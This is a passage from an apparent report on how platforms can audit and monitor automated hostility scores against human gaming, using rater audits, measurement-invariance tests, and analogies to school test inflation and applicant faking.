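Raters have to judge how hostile a post is, whereas engineers auditing a road can dig it up and measure the gravel. Even a perfect judgement wouldn't prove gaming, because a rater sees only the published post and not what its author would have written without the ranking. If the scorer gives a post 9 and raters give it 15, the author may have gamed the score, or the scorer may have scored an honest post wrongly.

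Suppose that for honest posts, the human rating minus the automated score averages zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. About 2.3% of honest posts would have a gap of 6 points or more by chance, so punishing authors for a single post would be unfair. Over 36 audited posts by the same author, the average gap has a standard error of 0.5 points, so an average gap of 2 points is very unlikely to be chance. But at an audit rate of 2.5%, collecting 36 audits takes 1,440 posts. An author who posts 400 times a month reaches that number in under four months, while one who posts once a day takes almost four years.

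Even a consistent gap doesn't prove intent, since the scorer might misread a producer's sarcasm every time. The platform could add the producer's average gap to their future scores instead of punishing them. This would resemble what HMRC does with information from an audit, and it would reduce the gain from gaming without requiring proof of intent. The correction would probably stay accurate longest for producers whose style and subjects stay the same.

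Keeping a record helps only if the producer keeps the account. Taxpayers can't easily replace their identity, but Meta took action against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, up from 692 million in the previous quarter (Meta, 2026). Meta caught these accounts, and many may never have had an audience, but their number suggests that accounts are easy to create. If a producer loses no more by replacing an account than it gains from one gamed post, F is at most g, and the platform in the earlier example would have to audit at least 62.5% of posts.

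Politicians and newspapers have more to lose, because their names and followers are hard to replace. The platform could make other accounts more valuable to their owners by giving new accounts less reach until they have built a record. This would also penalise honest newcomers.

Finally, platforms may be reluctant to impose large penalties for gaming a hostility score. Wording a political attack politely is legal, unlike taking public money from a road project. Demoting a party's account for three months during an election would bring accusations of interference, even if the audits were accurate. Publishing audit results might be easier to defend, and public disclosure did seem to matter to Indonesian officials. But some partisan audiences might see a bad rating from a technology company as a reason to support the politician who received it.

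### What platforms do with human raters

Meta and YouTube use random samples mainly to estimate how much harmful material people see. Meta calls this prevalence, the share of all content views that went to content violating its rules. It samples views so that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than one seen once (Facebook, 2019, *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*).

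According to Meta's current description of the method, people label each sampled post as violating or not. Sometimes two people review the same post, and a third breaks ties. Meta samples more heavily where it expects more violations, and for very rare violations it publishes only an upper limit. The measure covers parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but leaves out private messages.

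These samples have to be large because violations are rare. Meta gives an example range of 0.18% to 0.20%, and a simple random sample would need roughly 730,000 views to produce a range that narrow. Estimating average hostility takes a much smaller sample, because every post has a score, so every rating adds information.

YouTube publishes a similar figure, the Violative View Rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and combines their decisions into one estimate. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* argues that a violating video that gets thousands of views in a few hours may matter more than one that stays up for a day and gets 100 views.

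Google hired Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess the method in 2021. Analysis Group's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) quotes him calling it "thoroughly sensible". Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, states that Google funded the evaluation but that the conclusions are his own.

Both companies combine the labels into a figure for the whole platform. Meta's description of its method doesn't mention telling the author of a sampled post about the result or changing the author's reach. A sample like this could correct a hostility score, but it can't deter gaming unless producers expect the results to affect them.

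#### Raters and surveys that feed the ranking

Human judgements affect individual producers when platforms use them to train ranking models. For *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray, one of the researchers behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta. Stray said that Google gives its paid search raters a guide of about 200 pages on how to judge the quality of results. Facebook also uses scores from professional raters, and YouTube predicts whether people would rate a video as sensationalist or authoritative.

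Platforms also ask users about particular items. YouTube has asked whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading, and Facebook has asked whether a post was good for the world. A model trained on the answers then helps to rank other items, as with the Facebook surveys in the first section.

A model can use a few thousand human ratings to predict ratings for millions of posts, and so influence their ranking. But most producers are then judged only by these predictions, which they can game like any other automated score. To limit this, the platform has to keep collecting human ratings for randomly chosen new posts and compare them with the predictions. User surveys are weaker for this purpose, because people choose whether to answer and followers may be more willing than others to help an author they like.

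Human raters may also play a smaller part in future. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use AI tools to help measure prevalence. There is a reasonable case for this, since Meta claims in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that its AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But an auditor also has to be independent of the scorer, and language models make many of the same mistakes.

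### When the raters are wrong

Raters disagree about hostility, and most of the posts they audit will be honest, so even a modest error rate leads to many unfair penalties. Suppose a platform audits 2,500 posts, of which 25 are gamed. Each rater recognises 80% of gamed posts but wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The table compares one rater with panels of three, assuming that their errors are independent.

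| Who must agree that a post is gamed | Gamed posts caught | Honest posts penalised | Share of penalties deserved | Audit rate needed to deter gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 20 | 248 | 7% | 2.8% |
| At least two of three | 22 | 69 | 24% | 2.3% |
| All three | 13 | 2 | 84% | 3.8% |

The last column again uses g = 1 and F = 50. With one rater, the value is slightly higher than the 2.5% calculated earlier because honesty no longer guarantees safety, which makes gaming relatively more attractive.

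Requiring three raters to agree catches fewer gamed posts, but most of the penalties are deserved. If the platform requests another rating only when the previous rater sees gaming, 2,500 audits take about 2,800 ratings instead of 7,500. But raters who follow the same guidelines will share some mistakes, so more honest posts would be penalised than the table shows.

For comparison, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. So about 8% to 9% of its actions were mistaken, even though Meta was applying written content rules and didn't have to judge whether anyone had gamed a score.

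Shared errors are a bigger problem when the platform uses audits to correct its score, because the correction then includes them. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training and procedures for reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave a similar explanation for a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook. The platform could measure how much of such a change comes from the raters by having them rate some posts under both the old and the new instructions.

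#### Political bias

Partisan raters may judge attacks on their own side more harshly, and rating more posts doesn't remove this bias. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters support the party that a post attacks and give it an average hostility score of 16, while the other 30 give it 12. The overall average is 14.8, but it would be 13.2 if the group sizes were reversed. A platform can avoid this by averaging the scores within each party and then averaging the two results, which gives 14 in both cases.

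The platform could require raters from both parties to agree that a post is much more hostile than its score indicates before imposing a penalty. It should also assign posts to raters at random within each party, so that nobody can choose which politicians to judge. These rules would make it harder to punish one side unfairly, but a party's supporters could still protect its posts by refusing to find anything wrong with them. To discourage this, the platform could mix in posts on which raters from both parties have already agreed, and stop using raters who consistently misjudge them.

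The platform may also be biased, because it chooses and pays the raters and looks better when they find little hostility or gaming. The Gujarat experiment suggests that an outside body could reduce this bias by assigning the raters, paying them from a central fund and having independent people repeat a random share of their ratings. Paying for accuracy is riskier when raters judge hostility than when auditors measure pollution, because if accuracy means agreeing with other raters, people earn more by guessing the majority view than by giving their own.

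#### Writing for the raters

Producers who expect audits will also try to fool the auditors. They might use coded phrases that only followers recognise, or edit the post after most of its audience has seen it. If the rating guide is public, they can design posts around its examples. An audit that repeats the scorer's checklist is especially weak, because removing insults then improves both the automated score and the human rating. That is another reason to ask raters for one overall judgement.

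Raters should see what users saw, including images, links and the post as it appeared at the time of the sampled view. The platform can include some raters who know the author's usual audience and its slang. It can also survey readers after they see the post, which might reveal hostility that a detached rater misses.

Keeping secret which posts will be audited also helps. In Gujarat, factories knew the dates of their regular audits and could run their pollution controls just for the visit, so the researchers did not announce the repeat checks. If a platform draws its sample from past views, producers have to publish before anyone knows which posts the raters will see.

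## How can one tell whether a score still measures the same construct?

Tests of measurement invariance show whether the indicators behind a score still relate to the construct as they did before. They can catch gaming that changes only some indicators, but an edit that changes all of them together can look exactly like a real change in the construct. Detecting that kind of gaming requires evidence from outside the score, such as fresh human ratings or the effect of posts on readers.

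### What has to stay the same

In the measurement model from the first section, each indicator has an intercept, a loading and an error. Measurement invariance means that these stay the same over time, or between groups such as the supporters of two parties. Analysts test it in four steps, each adding a condition to the previous ones.

| Level | What must be the same | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
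| Configural | Which indicators reflect which construct | Treating the score as a measure of broadly the same thing |
| Metric | The loadings | Comparing relationships, such as whether hostile posts get more shares than they used to |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Comparing averages, such as whether posts are less hostile than in March |
| Residual | The error variances | Treating the indicators as equally precise in both periods |

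A platform needs equal intercepts to claim that its feed has become less hostile. Suppose authors learn to drop insults, so that a post at any given level of hostility gets an insult rating half a point lower than before. The average rating falls even though hostility hasn't changed. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats* examines whether a questionnaire on tobacco dependence works the same way online and on paper. It calls comparisons of averages meaningless when intercepts differ, unless the analyst removes the bias.

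Gaming can also change the loadings. If the most hostile authors remove the most insults from their writing, insults become a weaker sign of hostility, just as the rewarded features became a weaker sign of quality in the CHASE simulation.

According to *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*, most studies skip the last step, checking whether error variances are equal, because unequal ones don't distort comparisons of the construct's average. A platform has more reason to check, because it ranks individual posts and noisier ratings put more of them in the wrong place.

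To run the tests, an analyst fits a series of models to the ratings from both periods. The first model lets every loading, intercept and error variance differ between the periods. The second requires equal loadings, the third adds equal intercepts, and the fourth adds equal error variances. The models are nested: each is a restricted version of the one before, so it can't fit the data any better. The analyst checks whether each added restriction makes the fit so much worse that the restriction is probably false.

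With four indicators and two months, requiring equal loadings adds three restrictions. Requiring equal intercepts adds three more, not four, because the model now also estimates how much the construct's average changed. If three added restrictions are true, the chi-squared statistic, which measures misfit, rises by more than 7.8 in only 5% of samples.

With hundreds of thousands of posts, even a trivial difference can exceed that limit, so analysts also look at indices that depend less on sample size. Two studies of children's health questionnaires, *Comparisons of the Factor Structure and Measurement Invariance* and *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, both tolerate a change of about 0.01 in the comparative fit index and 0.015 in the root mean square error of approximation. According to the oral health study, researchers don't agree on the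 best cut-offs.

The method also works for longer series. *Measurement bias detection with Kronecker product restricted models for multivariate longitudinal data* applies it to 13 rounds of data on patients' quality of life. Requiring the same loadings and intercepts throughout clearly worsened the fit (p < .001), and relaxing the restrictions one at a time traced the poorer fit to three cases of bias.

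Ratings with only a few levels are harder to test. The tobacco study warns that the standard method may miss biased items in rating-scale data. The political ratings by Jia and colleagues have only three levels, and almost every post gets the lowest one on two of the eight variables, so the test has very little variation to use.

### A rise that the test catches and one that it misses

A hypothetical feed promotes posts that show respect for the other party. Its composite score is the average of four equally weighted indicators, each averaging 3 in March. The table shows three ways the composite could reach 3.25 in April.

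| Indicator | Loading | March | April, two indicators gamed | April, one edit raises all four | April, respect really rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | 1.0 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Assumes opponents mean well | 1.0 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Describes opposing views fairly | 1.2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Willing to compromise | 0.8 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
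| Composite score | | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

When authors game two of the four indicators, those two intercepts rise by 0.5 and the composite rises by 0.25, with no change in respect. A model that requires equal intercepts can attribute the changes in all four averages only to a single change in the construct. The best-fitting change is a rise of about 0.25, which implies that every indicator rises by 0.2 to 0.3. Since two rose by 0.5 and two didn't move, the model would fit badly, and with 1,000 posts a month the test would reject it.

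However, the rejection doesn't show which indicators went wrong. Respect may have stayed the same while authors gamed the indicators for polite wording and for assuming that opponents mean well. But the figures fit equally well if respect rose by 0.5 and the scorer became harsher on the other two indicators, by 0.6 and 0.4 points.

*Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites research suggesting that two indicators with equal intercepts are enough for an unbiased comparison of averages. In this example, two are enough only if the platform knows which two to trust. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, address how to find biased items when nobody knows in advance which are sound. Such methods must make some other assumption, typically that most items are unbiased, which fails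 if a producer games most of the indicators.

Now suppose that authors ask a language model to make their posts sound gracious, and that this one edit raises every indicator in proportion to its loading. If the edit is worth z units of the construct, each rating becomes:

xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼη + λⱼz + εⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼ(η + z) + εⱼ

The edit has exactly the same effect in the equation as a rise in the construct, so with z at 0.25, the April averages are identical to those after a real improvement of 0.25. The model fits perfectly at all four levels and wrongly estimates that posts have become more respectful. No test that uses only these four ratings can detect the mistake, however many posts the platform analyses.

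An edit would rarely match the loadings exactly, but it could still go undetected. If it raised all four indicators by 0.25, the averages would differ by at most about 0.05 from what a real improvement predicts, which a test on 1,000 posts a month could easily miss.

The platform therefore needs to compare the score with a measure that the edit doesn't affect. If human raters who judge posts as a whole give the same average in April as in March, respect probably hasn't risen. If readers from the other party feel better treated, at least part of the rise in the score is real.

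### School tests with questions that nobody practised for

American schools have long experience of test scores that rise faster than the skills they are meant to measure. States judge schools partly by their pupils' results on a state test. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies that compare these results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with lower stakes. In some studies, gains on state tests were two to six times as large as gains on NAEP. In one state, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation while NAEP scores didn't rise.

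New York had a particularly large gap between gains on its own test and gains on NAEP. In eighth-grade mathematics, the average state test score rose nearly seven times as much in the programme's first three years as the state's NAEP average did over the four years spanning that period. State officials publicly called the results misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

Teachers can inflate scores by coaching pupils on incidental features of a test. For example, questions about Pythagoras's theorem usually use triangles whose sides are whole numbers, because pupils can't work out square roots by hand. Some teachers therefore have pupils memorise the most common combinations, such as 3, 4 and 5. The pupils then get the answer right without learning the theorem.

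NAEP is an imperfect check on whether a state test score still measures the same construct, because it may not cover the right material, isn't available for every grade and subject, and pupils may not try as hard on it. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposed building the check into the state test by adding audit items, which cover relevant material but lack the predictable features of the usual items. For Pythagoras's theorem, an audit item might allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number.

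Koretz and colleagues tried this on New York's mathematics tests in three studies. They added six audit items to trial papers taken by small random samples of pupils, and later added four per pupil to the live tests. In a year when the state began to test topics it had previously left out, they also used the questions on those topics as audit items.

Pupils might do worse on audit items simply because those items are harder. Koretz and colleagues therefore examined whether the gap between ordinary and audit items was larger for pupils who were likely to have had more coaching, such as those who had scored just below the pass mark the year before, since small gains by these pupils improve a school's results the most. In many of the trials, the gap was larger where they expected coaching, including in poorer schools, but a number of trials showed no such difference. Most trials had few audit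 items or few pupils, which made inflation hard to detect, so the null results don't rule it out.

A platform could copy the idea by writing twelve indicators, ranking posts by eight of them and keeping four as audit indicators that never affect reach. It could also compare posts near a demotion cut-off, where a small edit gains the most reach, with posts far from it. Suppose posts near the cut-off improve by 2 points on the ranked indicators and by 0.5 on the audit indicators, while other posts improve by 0.6 and 0.5. The most likely explanation would be gaming near the cut-off.

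Audit indicators work only if the usual edits don't affect them, so asking readers a few questions would work better than running four more prompts on the same text.

### Retaking a test and leaking its questions

Research on ability tests shows that a score can pass the invariance tests and still be misleading. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews what happens when people retake ability tests or prepare for them. The table gives the average score gains in standard deviations.

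| What the test-taker did | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Retook the identical test | 0.37 to 0.42 |
| Retook a different version | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| Practised on sample questions | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| Had coaching | 0.33 to 0.64 |

Using a different version of a test often does little to prevent retest gains if its questions differ only on the surface. These gains can also last for years. According to *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, scores on a wide range of ability tests rose up to the third attempt and then seemed to level off.

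When researchers tested for invariance, they found no biased items and no change in how the tests related to one another or to general ability. By that standard, the test-takers had become more able. But the gains didn't extend to broader abilities. One prominent explanation, which Sommer and Arendasy find consistent with the evidence, is that people really do improve, but only in a narrow skill, because they learn better strategies for a particular type of question.

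Whether the invariance test missed anything therefore depends on the construct. The gain is real if a test is meant to measure skill at one type of spatial puzzle, but it is inflation if an employer uses the test to measure general ability. Detecting that inflation requires tests of other abilities.

A hostility score has the same ambiguity. Toning down a post makes it more polite, so indicators that mostly reflect politeness will behave normally.

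Leaked questions are easier to detect. When a test reuses questions that earlier test-takers have shared, those questions become easier and separate strong test-takers from weak ones less well. Answers to them also become correlated in ways that ability doesn't explain. A leak affects only some of the questions, much as gaming affected only two of the four indicators in the April example.

### Job applicants who fake

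Many employers use personality questionnaires to choose staff, and applicants can often guess which answers will impress. *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2025) describes two ways of estimating how many applicants fake their answers. In one study, researchers retested applicants anonymously and concluded that 30% to 50% had significantly raised their scores when applying. In another, researchers used a survey method that conceals each person's answer by adding randomness, so that people can safely admit to faking. They estimated that 32% of American applicants exaggerate their good qualities.

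Unlike practice on an ability test, faking tends to detectably change the structure of the data. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) explains that faking inflates correlations between items and between scales, which blurs the distinctions between traits. It also changes the rank order of applicants. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* adds that faking raises the average score, narrows the spread of scores, and makes them worse at predicting outcomes.

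Faking is visible in these tests because they measure several traits that should be fairly separate. Applicants who want to look good claim to be hard-working, calm and friendly, so scores on these traits become more correlated. Faking could go unnoticed in a test of a single trait, because items that rise and fall together look like good indicators of that trait.

A platform that measures only hostility has the same blind spot. It could also rate a trait that is barely related to hostility but changes when a language model smooths an author's wording, such as formality. If formality had little relation to hostility scores before the launch, but formal posts increasingly get low scores afterwards, the platform should suspect that authors are rewriting posts to lower their scores.

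*What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* (2025) models faking as a dimension separate from the personality traits. Its simulations suggest that this is worthwhile, especially when people have faked. To do the same, a platform would need several ratings that rewriting and real change affect differently.

The anonymous retest is the more direct check, because it compares the same people with and without a reason to fake. Platforms can't easily ask politicians to write their posts again with nothing at stake, but they can compare posts that compete for reach with similar posts that don't. Shen compared online and print headlines in this way.

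### Consistent ratings of the wrong thing

A language model can give a text the same rating every time without measuring what the researcher intended. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied the European Commission's public consultation on regulating AI. They found 348 participants, including companies, public authorities and private citizens, who had both written a submission and answered survey questions. The language model Qwen3.5 rated each submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, about rights and about whether AI systems can explain their decisions.

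Five runs of the model gave almost identical ratings, with agreement above .99, where 1 is perfect. But the ratings correlated with the same participants' survey answers at only .03 for safety, .10 for explainability and .18 for rights. The model's ratings of concern about rights also correlated almost as strongly with the survey question on explainability (.16) as with the one on rights.

Part of the mismatch may come from the difference between the questions. The prompt asked whether the text discussed safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the participant was about them. An author can discuss a risk at length in a submission because the regulator expects it, regardless of how concerned they are.

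The mismatch also differed between groups. Compared with their survey answers, business associations expressed more concern in their submissions (a gap of +1.00 on a standardised scale) and public authorities expressed less (−0.70). A researcher who used the text ratings in place of survey answers would therefore misjudge some groups more than others. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't claim that the survey is the true measure, and they tested only one model on one consultation.

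The low correlations don't carry over directly to a feed, because a hostility score rates the post and not its author's private feelings. The lesson about checking still applies, though. If a platform runs its scorer five times and gets the same answer, that shows the scorer is consistent, but a post that fools it once will probably fool it every time.

Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *From Traces to Measures*, recommend treating several prompts like the questions in a survey. A researcher first checks that the prompts measure some common thing, then compares the ratings with outside evidence to check that it is the right thing. Simons and colleagues adapted survey questions about how certain, important and moral people's attitudes are into prompts for rating tweets. The prompts agreed with one another well but passed only some of the tests against outside evidence. The researchers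 also advise repeating both checks on new samples, since a measure that is valid for one population or source of text may not be valid for another.

#### When the scorer or the language changes

A platform that uses another company's model may not control when that model changes. Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, list model updates among the factors that may affect a language model's ratings, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

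Even a small change to the set-up can change the scores. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Measure*, had a language model rate how much online hotel reviews overload the reader with information. When they reworded the definition in the prompt, the new ratings correlated with the old ones at only .54. Newer models may be steadier, but a platform should treat any change of model or prompt as a new scorer until it has compared the new scores with the old ones.

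Keeping the scorer fixed avoids this problem, but the meanings of words still change. Deng and Li studied posts by 177,829 users of Keep, a Chinese fitness app, from 2015 to 2021. They represented each word as a point in space, with words used in similar contexts close together. To measure commitment to a goal, they drew a line from words such as "delay" and "hesitation" to words such as "determination" and "persistence". A user's score depended on how far along that line the average position of their words fell.

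To check whether the line stayed the same, Deng and Li built a word map for each year and aligned it to a map for the whole period. The line's direction varied between years, more for some constructs than for others. But after 2016 the words stayed in nearly the same order along it, so "determination" would still rank above "hesitation". The app started in 2015, when there was much less text. Deng and Li regard this result as support for comparing scores over time, but not as full proof of measurement invariance.

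Their study tests for changes in language, not for gaming. Political words may also change faster than fitness words, since parties often adopt each other's insults or give old phrases new meanings. A fixed scorer would then slowly lose accuracy even if nobody tried to game it.

### Telling four causes of drift apart

If a platform's average hostility score falls by 3 points in six months, people may be gaming the scorer, the language may have changed, the company hosting the scorer may have updated it, or posts may really have become less hostile. A platform can separate these causes by using both fixed reference posts and newly sampled ones.

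| Cause | Scores of the reference posts | Gap between scorer and human raters on new posts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | Usually change | Changes for all kinds of authors |
| Changing language | Stay the same | Changes for all kinds of authors |
| Gaming | Stay the same | Changes mainly for authors who gain from a better score |
| Real change in hostility | Stay the same | Stays the same, because both ratings change together |

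A workable monitoring procedure has six steps:

1. **Save reference posts before the launch.** The platform draws perhaps 1,000 posts at random and stores them as users saw them, together with their automated scores and human ratings. It keeps the selection secret.
2. **Rescore them every day.** The posts haven't changed, so any shift beyond the scorer's normal variation means that the model or its settings have changed.
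3. **Test new posts for invariance every month.** This needs no human ratings, so the platform can use large samples. A failed test shows that something has changed, but a passed test doesn't rule out gaming.
4. **Have people rate a random sample of new posts every month.** The platform mixes in some reference posts without telling the raters. If their ratings of those posts change, the raters' standards have changed.
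5. **Repeat this for authors with little to gain.** These could be people posting in a part of the platform where the hostility score doesn't affect reach.
6. **Measure effects on readers once or twice a year.** This guards against edits that fool both the scorer and the raters.

#### Dividing up a fall of 3 points

Suppose that the average automated score of ranked posts falls from 14 in January to 11 in July. The scorer's average for the reference posts falls from 14 to 13.5, so a change in the scoring model accounts for half a point of the fall. Human ratings of new posts fall from 14 to 13, while the raters' average for the reference posts stays the same, which means that one point of the fall is real.

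That leaves 1.5 points. Among authors with nothing to gain, the automated average has fallen by 0.8 points more than the human average. The change of model accounts for 0.5 points of this, and the other 0.3 probably comes from changes in language.

| Cause | Part of the fall |
|---|---|
| Changed model | 0.5 |
| Real change in hostility | 1.0 |
| Changing language | 0.3 |
| Gaming | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.0 |

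The platform can also estimate gaming more quickly by comparing two groups of posts. The automated average fell by 2 points more than the human average among ranked posts, and by 0.8 points more among posts by authors with nothing to gain. The difference, 1.2 points, is the estimate of gaming. A changed model affects both groups alike, so its effect cancels out, and the platform doesn't need the reference posts for this part of the calculation.

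If the platform has people rate 1,000 posts from each group in each month (4,000 ratings in total), and the gap between human and automated ratings has a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimate of gaming is accurate to within about 0.4 points. Separate estimates for each party or topic would require more ratings.

The calculation relies on the two groups being similar. If people in the comparison group talk about gardening while ranked authors talk about elections, political language could change without affecting the comparison group, and the change would look like gaming. Ordinary users in the comparison group may also copy the style of successful accounts without any interest in reach, which would make gaming look like a general change in language.

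A model update can also affect the scores of new posts differently from those of old ones. The updated model might rate the January posts exactly as before but score posts that use July's slang more accurately. If the platform can keep a copy of the old model, it should run both versions on the new posts. It may not be able to keep a copy of a hosted model, which is a reason to use at least one scorer that it can store and run itself.

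#### Keeping the reference posts useful

The platform can keep its reference posts up to date by adding new ones each month and retiring old ones, as long as each month's set overlaps with the next.

Small errors build up when a platform links one month to another in this way. If each monthly link has a standard error of 0.1 points, and the errors are independent, a chain of 12 links has a standard error of about 0.35. A platform that keeps a fixed core of posts can compare the beginning and end of the year directly.

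Ideally, the posts should also stay secret from whoever trains the scorer. If a company trained its next model on them, that model might rate them correctly from memory while misjudging new posts. A platform that sends its reference posts to a hosted model every day should check whether its contract lets the provider train on them.

#### Checking the effect on readers

Human raters, like the scorer, can mistake politeness for a lack of hostility. To check for this, the platform could show some readers a feed of January posts that scored 9 and others a feed of July posts with the same score. If the July posts leave readers colder towards the other party, a score of 9 may no longer mean what it did in January.

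News events could also explain the difference, so the platform should include high-scoring posts from both January and July. If those posts have the same effect in both months but low-scoring posts have become more harmful, gaming is the more likely explanation.

This check needs many readers. In the experiment on X, the effect on warmth was only about 2 points out of 100. If readers' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, each of the four groups needs about 4,900 readers to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between the two changes. A large platform could run the check once or twice a year, but between checks it would have to rely on human ratings to notice gaming.
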